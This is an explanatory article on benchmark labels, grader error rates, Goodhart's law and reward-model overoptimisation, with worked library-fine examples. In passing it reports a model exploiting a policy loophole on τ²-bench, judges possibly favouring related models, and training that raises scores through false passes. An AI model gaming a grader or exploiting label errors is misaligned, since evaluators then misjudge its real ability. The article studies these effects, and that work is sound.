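# Benchmark labels treated as ground truth: how evaluation comes to optimise for a proxy

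## What is a benchmark's ground truth, and when is it only a proxy?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to an AI system to measure what it can do. The system produces an output for each item, a marking procedure sorts the outputs into right and wrong (or grades them), and the share marked right becomes the score. People then act on the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two typical reasons for running an evaluation: to compare models, and to assess the risk that someone misuses a model for cyberattacks. It is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

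The marking procedure compares each output with a label, the recorded verdict or answer that decides whether the output counts as right. The labels that a benchmark treats as correct are usually called "ground truth". The term is misleading because it describes only the labels' role in scoring, and labels can fill that role without anyone having checked them.

The target behind a benchmark's labels is the quality its makers want to measure, such as correct reasoning or working code. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a language model's capability directly, as one measures a person's height, so a benchmark can only supply indicators of it. A proxy label comes from something other than the target itself, so it can differ from the target.

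Most labels are proxies, though some are much closer to the target than others. If the target is accurate forecasting, the label can be what happened. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, add medical scans, where a biopsy or surgery eventually confirms or rules out a tumour, and fraud detection, where an investigation establishes whether fraud occurred. They recommend scoring against such outcomes wherever they exist, even if they arrive late or cost a lot. Benchmarks for language models often have no comparable outcome to score against.

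### One task, four kinds of label

Suppose a library charges 20 pence for each day a book is overdue, excluding Sundays, up to a maximum of £5. A researcher wants to know whether language models can apply written rules like these, so that ability is the target.

The simplest label is an entry in an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. For example, an item might ask what a borrower owes on a book due on Friday 1 May and returned on Tuesday 12 May, if the library charges 20 pence for each day late except Sundays. The book is eleven days late, two of those days are Sundays, and nine days at 20 pence make £1.80. If the person who wrote the key forgot the Sundays, the key says £2.20. The benchmark then marks the correct answer wrong and gives the mark to any model that also forgot the Sundays.

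Grading can mislead even when the answer key is correct. If the key is £1.80, a program that compares answers character by character will reject "180p". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists this brittleness towards valid variations among the weaknesses of grading by code. A model may also arrive at £1.80 through two errors that cancel out, or because the question and its answer were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In both cases, the right answer is poor evidence that the model can apply the rules.

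Now the researcher asks for a program that calculates the fine for any pair of dates, and runs it against a suite of software tests. The suite contains five loans, all less than three weeks overdue. The £5 cap only matters after 25 chargeable days, so a program that ignores the cap passes every test. The tests can also fail a correct program, for example by calling it under a name that wasn't in the instructions. Anthropic describes a real example of this kind of error from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks. An audit (a check of the labels against more careful judgement) showed that an agent could fail through no fault of its own when a task asked for a script without saying where to save it and the tests looked for it in a particular location.

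For the third kind of label, the researcher has the model write a letter explaining the fine to the borrower, and a person rates it from 1 to 5 because no answer key could list every good letter. A rater who doesn't redo the sum may give full marks to a warm, well-organised letter that gives the wrong fine, £2.20, and another rater may mark down a correct letter for being curt.

Resnick and colleagues distinguish tasks with an objective ground truth, where each item has one correct answer and disagreement between raters is noise, from tasks with a subjective one, where disagreement reflects real differences of judgement. Of the two ratings, the sum owed is objective and courtesy is subjective. If eight borrowers in ten find a letter courteous, that eight-to-two split is the ground truth for the letter, and a majority vote would discard it. For subjective tasks, Resnick and colleagues therefore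 advise scoring the system against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

Finally, the researcher can use a judge, which is a language model that grades outputs. The judge receives the library's rules, the letter and grading instructions, and returns a pass or a fail. It can grade thousands of letters in an afternoon. Anthropic notes that such graders can give different results from one run to the next and need to be calibrated against human graders. A judge can also overlook the Sundays, just as the model under test did, and pass the incorrect letter. If the researcher has tuned the judge to agree with human raters who never redid the sum, its labels are a proxy for the raters' labels, which are themselves only a proxy for whether the letters are correct.

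Sometimes it is unclear whether a label is correct because the benchmark's target is unsettled. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed an item about booking a flight in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic counts this as good work marked wrong. That is correct if the target is serving the customer, but the label looks defensible if the target is doing what the airline intended. Checking the label can't settle which of the two the benchmark was meant to measure.

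Convenience can also determine what a benchmark measures, without anyone intending it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A researcher who wanted to measure rule-following and clear explanation may end up with a benchmark of sums, because sums are easy to check against an answer key.

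### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has high reliability but lacks validity. Reliability is how consistently a method gives the same verdict on the same thing, while validity is how far its verdicts track the target and nothing else. Repeated weighing cannot reveal the scale's error, so the owner needs to compare it with a second scale that she has reason to trust.

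The answer key with £2.20 in it is a scale of this kind. It returns the same verdict on the same answer for ever.

*Validity* usually has a wider sense in discussions of benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, concerns construct validity, which means that a benchmark measures the concept it claims to measure. According to the review, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. Bad labels are enough to damage construct validity, but it can also be low when every label is correct. For example, a benchmark of library fines would be a poor measure of legal reasoning even with a flawless answer key.

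One classical test of construct validity compares benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* takes it from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate across models (convergent validity), and the correlations should also separate mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). The test can catch a benchmark whose scores don't fit this pattern. It is weaker at detecting faults that similar benchmarks share, since two benchmarks whose labels reward the same irrelevant habit would also have correlated scores.

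### Two error rates and a measure of agreement

A label can be wrong in two ways. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong outputs labelled as passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct outputs labelled as fails. The two rates have different denominators, which you can't see from a single accuracy figure. Suppose a careful reader checks 200 of the library letters and finds 150 correct and 50 wrong. The judge had passed 141 of the correct letters and 10 of the wrong ones. Its false-fail rate is 9 in 150, or 6 per cent, and its false-pass rate is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent. Its accuracy is still 90.5 per cent, because it gave the right verdict on 181 of the 200 letters.

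A model's true score can't be recovered from its benchmark score even if the key's error rates on both yes and no questions are known. In an example adapted from Resnick and colleagues, a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, half with the true answer yes, and the key is wrong on five of each half. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90. A second model answers 20 questions wrongly but also scores 90, because the key has the same wrong answer on ten of them. The models differ in how often their mistakes coincide with the key's, which can't be worked out from the key's error rates. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that a system's errors are unrelated to those of human labellers.

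Often nobody has a careful reader to hand, and the only evidence about the labels is how well two labellers agree. Raw agreement flatters them. If almost everything deserves a pass, two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

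$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two labellers each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of the 100. If each handed out passes at random at that rate, both would pass an item with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 82 per cent, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.08}{0.18} \approx 0.44.$$

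A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.44 is much less impressive than "90 per cent agreement". The labellers both passed 85 items, both failed 5, and disagreed on the remaining 10. The second labeller failed only half of the ten items that the first failed, so they agree little on which outputs are bad, which is the question that matters most. If each had passed 50 items, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

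Kappa measures reliability, so two labellers who follow the same faulty instructions can reach a kappa of 1. Researchers often accept labels if their kappa is above a customary threshold, but Resnick and colleagues show that such labels can still yield misleading scores.

### Goodhart's law

The label errors discussed so far were accidents that nobody was trying to exploit, but that changes once people start working to raise the score.

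The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to use the quantity of money in the economy as a guide for controlling inflation, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. Many of these relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart's law, in his wording, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2006) repeated that wording in an article on the European Central Bank.

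In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account in his own words, Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He gives two reasons why it holds so often. People whose performance is measured change their behaviour to meet the measure, and the authorities who set the measure may ignore this when they notice it, because they want to report success.

The popular version of the law came later, from another field. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, restated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), gave it the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is the number people are told to reach, which for a benchmark is the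 score. In benchmarking, however, "target" means the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, which closely resembles benchmarking, schools in Texarkana experimented with paying outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching, but lost this value when the scores became the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. They also complain that people now use Goodhart's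 name so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous, and they sort the failures into distinct variants.

Goodhart's law does not hold in every case. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes the writer Noah Smith, who gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, governments promoted hand-washing for that reason, and the relationship survived. It probably survived because washing hands removes germs, so more hand-washing leads to less disease. Some benchmark labels work the same way. If a test suite is so thorough that the only practical way to pass is to write a working program, optimising for the score also optimises for working programs. Goodhart's law applies where there is an easier way to pass, and every false pass is an example of one.

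### Measured and assumed reliability

Checking a sample of a benchmark's labels can show, at least in part, whether a system can pass by using shortcuts. Unless someone has done this on the benchmark's own data and reported the result, its reliability is assumed rather than measured.

Evaluators can easily miss that a judge was checked on different outputs from those it now scores, because they have a real agreement figure to cite. A team might find that its judge agrees with careful readers on 95 per cent of letters from a weak model, whose mistakes are glaring. It then uses the judge on a stronger model, whose wrong letters are fluent and nearly right. The 95 per cent figure applies only to the first model's letters. For this reason, the International Network asks evaluators in its guidance to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Goodhart's law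 adds a reason to repeat the validation, since tuning a model to score well with the judge makes its outputs different from those on which the team checked the judge.

Sample size also matters. If none of 100 randomly chosen labels is wrong, the error rate across the full set could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few that people grade by hand, even if the automatic signal is slightly worse. This is reasonable if the signal really is only slightly worse, which someone has to measure. For a model that gets about half its items right, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points with 100 items and 1 point with 2,500. But adding items reduces only the random error. If the labels cause a fifth of all wrong outputs to be marked correct, that will happen at any scale,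 and the larger benchmark will give a more precise estimate of an inflated score.

Some common safeguards measure less than they seem to. Anthropic's guide recommends a reference solution for every task, a known working output that passes all the graders. This proves that the task is solvable and that the labels accept at least one correct output, but not how many other correct outputs they reject. It also doesn't measure the false-pass rate, which requires collecting wrong outputs and grading them. Official guidance on such checks is still new. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until March 2026 on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

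## How do wrong labels change scores and rankings?

Errors in the labels change a benchmark's scores even if nobody has tried to exploit them. The size of the change depends on the two error rates and on how good the model is. Let $p$ be the true pass rate, the share of a model's outputs that really are correct. The labels accept all of the correct outputs except the false fails, and they also accept some wrong outputs, the false passes. The observed pass rate is therefore

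$$\text{observed} = (1 - \text{false-fail}) \times p + \text{false-pass} \times (1 - p).$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) both use this formula to study language-model judges. It also applies to answer keys, software tests and human raters, as long as every verdict is a pass or a fail.

The judge that graded the 200 library letters had a false-fail rate of 6 per cent and a false-pass rate of 20 per cent. Since 75 per cent of the letters were correct, the formula gives 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 75.5 per cent. This is very close to the truth, but only because the nine correct letters that the judge failed almost cancel out the ten wrong letters that it passed. If the same judge graded a weaker and a stronger model with the same error rates, the errors would no longer cancel:

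| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Share of recorded fails that were really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.2% | 3% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 59% |

The weak model writes mostly wrong letters, so the judge has many chances to pass one by mistake. The strong model writes few wrong letters, so most of the judge's errors on them are false fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which raw scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. In one of its illustrations, the false-pass rate is 30 per cent and the false-fail rate is 10 per cent, so raw scores are too high when the true pass rate is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above.

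The last column matters to anyone who reads a model's failures to learn what it can't do. For the strongest of these three models, more than half of the answers marked as failures would be good letters.

### Equal error rates shrink the gaps but keep the order

The formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{observed} = \text{false-pass} + (1 - \text{false-fail} - \text{false-pass}) \times p.$$

If the error rates are the same for every model, the first term adds the same amount to every score and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The measured gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − false-fail − false-pass. For the library judge this factor is 0.74, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.4 points. The models stay in the correct order as long as the factor is above zero. At zero, the labels pass wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and the score contains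 no information about the target.

Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, after a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests. Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should use it to choose a judge, because overall accuracy can favour a different one. In one of their examples, two judges checked 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 per cent violated a policy. Judge A caught 76 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57 per cent and wrongly flagged 8 per cent. Judge B was more accurate overall, at 90 per cent against 85, because most responses were harmless and it wrongly flagged fewer of them. But the shrinkage factor was 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A would preserve more of any real difference between two models.

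If wrong labels halve the gap between two systems' scores, an evaluator needs roughly four times as many items to distinguish that gap from chance. Using more items with less accurate labels may still be worthwhile if the labels are cheap, and Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give a mathematical argument that it often is. They consider two classifiers (systems that answer yes-or-no questions) and labels that are each correct with probability $q$, where $q$ is better than chance. If the labels' errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, the gap is multiplied by $2q - 1$.

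Suppose $q$ is 0.8, so the factor is 0.6. Taking the majority vote of three labels on each item raises label accuracy to about 0.9 and the factor to 0.79, roughly a third higher. The same money would buy one label each for three times as many items, which divides the random error by about 1.7 and so helps more. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier once the labelling budget is large enough. They also checked smaller budgets numerically, across more than four billion combinations of settings, and found the same result. Their advice assumes that extra unlabelled items cost little and that the label errors don't systematically favour the worse classifier.

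*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) makes a similar argument for faulty items. If a tenth of the items are faulty and two models do equally well on those items, the gap shrinks by a tenth. Correcting for this scales up the gap and its standard error by the same amount, so the statistical significance of the ranking doesn't change. The faulty items still do harm, since a clean benchmark of the same size would have shown a larger gap before any correction. The assumption that the models do equally well on them is also strong. On the library item with £2.20 as its key, for example, a model that fails to account for Sundays scores higher than one that does.

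### Ceilings on honest scores

Under the formula, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − false-fail. If 6 per cent of the entries in an answer key are wrong, that model scores 94 per cent. A model can score higher only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key. A score of 97 per cent would mean that at least three percentage points came from wrong answers, perhaps through shared mistakes or contamination.

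The ceiling can be very low when the labels come from people who often make mistakes. Resnick and colleagues simulated a classifier that was right on 99 per cent of items, half of which were positive. The simulated raters were wrong on 20 per cent of the positive items and 30 per cent of the negative ones. The classifier scored 74 per cent against a single rater and 88 per cent against the majority vote of five. In the least noisy scenario, the raters agreed with a kappa of 0.82, which many researchers would consider good, but the classifier scored only 94 per cent against one rater. Taken at face value, these scores imply an error rate of between 6 and 26 per cent, although the true rate was 1 per cent.

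### Different error rates can reverse the order

Labels do more damage when they treat two models differently. Suppose model X is truly right on 70 per cent of items and model Y on 66 per cent. The false-fail rate is 5 per cent for both, but the false-pass rate is 10 per cent for X and 25 per cent for Y. The observed scores are

$$X: \; 0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.695$$

$$Y: \; 0.95 \times 0.66 + 0.25 \times 0.34 = 0.712$$

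Y therefore leads by 1.7 points on the benchmark, although X is actually better by 4 points. The benchmark ranks Y above X once Y's false-pass rate exceeds 20 per cent, even though the labels are still right about most outputs from both models.

A judge that favours one developer's models could produce a difference like this. Collot and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, but warn that this assumption fails if the judge prefers its own outputs or those of related models.

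The rates can also differ without any favouritism. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge is rarely equally reliable on everything it grades, and that a single pair of error rates mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose a judge passes 5 per cent of outputs with glaring mistakes and 30 per cent of outputs with subtle ones, whichever model wrote them. If a fifth of X's mistakes and four fifths of Y's are subtle, the judge passes 10 per cent of X's wrong outputs and 25 per cent of Y's, the same rates as in the example. Y gains because its mistakes are harder to spot. Answer keys can similarly favour a model that shares more of their mistakes than other models do.

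Fiedler found a reversal of this kind on real data. He compared two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. According to the answer key, Gemma was right on 76.6 per cent of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8 per cent. When the language model Mistral Large judged their reasoning, Gemma scored 69.9 and Qwen 82.6. This put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.9 to 17.3.

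False fails explain much of this. On a separate set of questions, the judge rejected about 25 per cent of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1 per cent of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen well ahead, so Qwen's lead can't be explained by a judge favouring its own model family.

Some of the discrepancy may not have been the judges' fault. They assessed whether each model's reasoning, shown without the final answer, was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, while the comparison labels recorded only whether the final answer matched the key. If Gemma often reached the right letter through poor or incomplete reasoning, some of the "false fails" may have been fair assessments of that reasoning. The judged ranking is still wrong, though, for an evaluator who wants to know how often the models choose the right answer.

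Biology was the worst of the four subjects Fiedler tested. Across the four subjects and both judges, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead in five of eight comparisons, and in four of those the confidence interval excluded a tie. Two of these four were in mathematics, where the models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points. In law, Mistral Large's scores gave a gap of 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, but only because they were too high for both models by similar amounts. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

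Correcting a model's score requires trusted labels for that model's own outputs, since error rates measured on another model may not apply. For benchmarks with fixed labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) warns that common label errors make practitioners more likely to choose a model that isn't the best.

### Why more items don't help

A confidence interval usually reflects only the random error, which shrinks as items are added, so it can tighten around the wrong score.

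Suppose X and Y each answer a separate random sample of 200 items. The 95 per cent interval around the observed gap runs from about 11 points in Y's favour to 7 in X's. This is too wide to show which model is better, but it contains the true gap of 4 points in X's favour. With 10,000 items each, the interval runs from 3.0 to 0.4 points in Y's favour, which excludes both a tie and the true gap. The larger benchmark is also much less likely to identify X as the better model. X would come out ahead by chance a little over a third of the time with 200 items, but less than 1 per cent of the time with 10,000.

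Dorner and Hardt advise preferring more items over better labels, except when label accuracy depends on which classifier is right. They show that only the items on which two classifiers disagree affect their ranking. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, only the better classifier is right on 100 items and only the worse one is right on 60, so the true gap is 40 items. If 95 per cent of the labels are correct in both groups, the expected gap is 36 items and the ranking stays the same. But if label accuracy falls below 77 per cent in the group of 100 and stays at 95 per cent in the other, the worse classifier is expected to score higher. This could easily happen if the better classifier earns its lead on hard questions, which labellers are also most likely to get wrong.

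### When three raters are worse than one

Asking several people to label each item and taking the majority vote usually makes the labels more accurate. It brought the score of the simulated classifier above much closer to the truth. However, Resnick and colleagues prove that more accurate labels can give a worse ranking. In their example, scoring against one rater's labels puts two classifiers in the right order, but scoring against the majority vote of three raters reverses their order.

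The example has three kinds of item. The last two columns give the accuracy of the classifiers, here called C and D:

| Kind of item | Share of items | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | C is right | D is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | 20% | 96% | 99.5% | 90% | 60% |
| Clear negative | 40% | 90% | 97.2% | 60% | 80% |
| Borderline positive | 40% | 54% | 56.0% | 80% | 50% |

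C's true accuracy is 74 per cent and D's is 64. C leads by 61.52 to 61.44 when both are scored against a single rater, but D leads by 63.31 to 63.14 when they are scored against the panel. Voting makes the labels 7 points more accurate on clear negatives, where D is the better classifier, but only 2 points more accurate on borderline items, where C is better. Switching to the panel therefore raises D's score more than C's.

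Resnick and colleagues attach three conditions to this result. Each item must have one objectively correct answer, a mistake must do the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline, and the true answers must be unavailable for scoring. They think all three conditions rarely hold at once in practice. The reversal also requires fairly specific values. In their other example, which scores the classifiers' probability estimates, it happens only when one classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9 and 96.1 per cent. How often such reversals occur with real raters is an open question.

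The small size of the differences is another reason not to read the result as a general case against panels. Reliably distinguishing C from D would take several hundred thousand items with panel scores, and even more with single-rater scores. An evaluator with a few thousand items would probably see a tie under either method and miss a true lead of ten points.

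## How does optimising a score exploit errors in its labels?

A developer who keeps whatever scores well can exploit false passes without knowing about them, because a wrong output marked as correct raises the score as much as a correct one.

In a simplified version of the library example, the judge passes every correct letter. It also passes wrong letters that are fluent, with the wrong sum inside a confident explanation, and fails those that are clumsy. A model that writes 75 correct letters in 100 scores 80, because five of its 25 wrong letters are fluent. Its developer then trains it until no letter fails. If half of the 20 clumsy letters become correct and the other half become fluent but stay wrong, the model writes 85 correct letters and scores 100. Its score has risen by 20 points, twice the increase in correct letters. The judge has not changed, but its false-pass rate has risen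 from 20 to 100 per cent because all the remaining wrong letters are fluent.

### How the pressure reaches the labels

The mildest way to exploit label errors is to choose between versions of a model. A team might train 100 versions, score them all and release the best. None of the versions was trained on the labels, but the team uses the labels to choose, which favours versions whose mistakes are scored as correct. Publishing only the best of several results has a similar effect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting, training on the benchmark's items and tuning a model to its raters' preferences among the practices that weaken the link between a benchmark score and the underlying ability.

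Teams also tune the prompt (the instructions a model receives) and the scaffold (the software around it, which might supply a calculator or let it retry). They typically make a change, run the benchmark and keep the change if the score goes up. Telling the model to write "£1.80" instead of "180p" raises the score by stopping a correct answer from being marked wrong. But telling it to charge for every day of the delay also raises the score if the answer key wrongly charges for Sundays, and a team that only looks at the total can't tell these changes apart.

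A third route is training on data graded the same way as the benchmark. If the person who forgot the Sundays also wrote the answers in the training set, the model learns to make the same mistake. It then scores higher on test items it has never seen, so a search for contamination finds nothing. Large image models can pick up label errors this way, as the next section describes.

Using the benchmark's grader as a training reward creates the strongest pressure to exploit errors in its labels. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, the grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Choosing the best-scoring of 100 versions extracts less than 7 bits of information from the labels, roughly the answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Reinforcement learning can use a separate score for each of millions of outputs, so it can find false passes too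 rare to appear in an audit of a few hundred labels. A later section covers some developers who build whole systems around a judge in this way.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can separate it from the goal.

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. If raters mark letters from 100 models, the top model is probably good, but it probably also had lenient raters. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scorers.

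In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among letters of 50 to 200 words, the longer ones may be better because they explain the charge, so a judge tuned on them learns to reward length. It then gives top marks to a 2,000-word letter in which the borrower can't find the sum. This error arises because the judge's rule came from too narrow a range of examples. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds it wasn't designed for.

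*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the score in a way that doesn't change the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose that letters citing the relevant library rule usually have the right sum, because better models do both. A team that instructs its model to cite the rule will raise the model's score without improving its arithmetic. Giving the model the test answers is a cruder example.

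*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. A vendor who knows that the library will buy whichever model tops the benchmark can study the judge and train a model to write in the style the judge passes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare some of these cases to a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the reward the British authorities paid for dead ones.

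The categories overlap, and a forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because a score that suffers only from regressional Goodhart is still a useful guide.

### Keeping the best of 100

Suppose a team has 100 candidate models whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Label errors add independent noise to each model's score, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5625. The scores then have a variance of 1.5625, or a standard deviation of 1.25. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.25, or about 3.13.

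To find the winner's expected quality, multiply its score by the share of the variance that comes from true quality:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5625} = 0.64, \qquad 0.64 \times 3.13 \approx 2.01.$$

The other 1.13 points are label error that happened to favour the winner. Larger searches give the following results:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
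| 10 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 4.81 | 3.08 | 1.73 |

Searching more candidates increases the overstatement, but it also increases the winner's true quality. A team that could see true quality would get 2.51 from the best of 100, so selecting by the flawed labels still achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain. Under these assumptions, selecting by a proxy is well worth doing, provided that nobody treats the winner's score as its true quality.

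*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In this example, the correction multiplies the winning score by 0.64. But that factor depends on the variance of the label error, which a team can only learn by comparing some labels with more accurate ones.

Testing the winner again on fresh items also helps if its error was just the luck of which items the benchmark contained.

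### When more searching makes the result worse

The factor of 0.64 assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a bug in the grader that adds 20 points to its score. Among 100 candidates, probably none will trigger the bug, and the winner's expected true quality is about 1.8. Among 1,000 candidates, it is more likely than not that at least one will, and that candidate will beat all those that don't, however good they are. The winner's expected true quality is then about 1.1, so searching ten times as many candidates produces a worse model on average.

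If the bug always added exactly 20 points, an even larger search would find several candidates with it, and the highest-scoring one would again be the best of them. With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a rarer and larger error left to find, because the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only outputs that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold, both for errors that are independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the surviving outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising without limit.

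El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Pass-or-fail labels offer some protection, because one wrong label can change the score by at most one item. Open-ended scores, such as a program's speed or a trading system's profit, have no such limit. Capping them isn't always a solution. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

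Even when errors are light-tailed, stronger selection can stop raising quality if the error depends on quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the labels are exactly right for outputs more than one standard deviation from average, while the error for middling outputs has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to a middling output with a large positive error, so very strong selection can't raise average quality much above one standard deviation. Human raters could easily produce this pattern, since they tend to be surest about the best and worst work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account of Goodhart's law that doesn't assume the error is independent of quality.

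### Measuring overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of these effects date from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family, which are far weaker than current ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train other models, so they also optimise for its errors.

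Measuring the true gain would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers were really improving.

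They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning with the proxy's score as the reward. To track how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution of answers has changed from where it started. For best-of-*n* it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ for its square root and $R$ for the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the results:

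$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it is later pulled down. Both have separate values for each method and can change with the size of the proxy. In best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Past the peak, further optimisation makes the answers worse while the proxy's scores keep rising, which is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions were still accurate when they tested it with up to 60,000.

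Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the damage and raised gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score achieved at a given distance.

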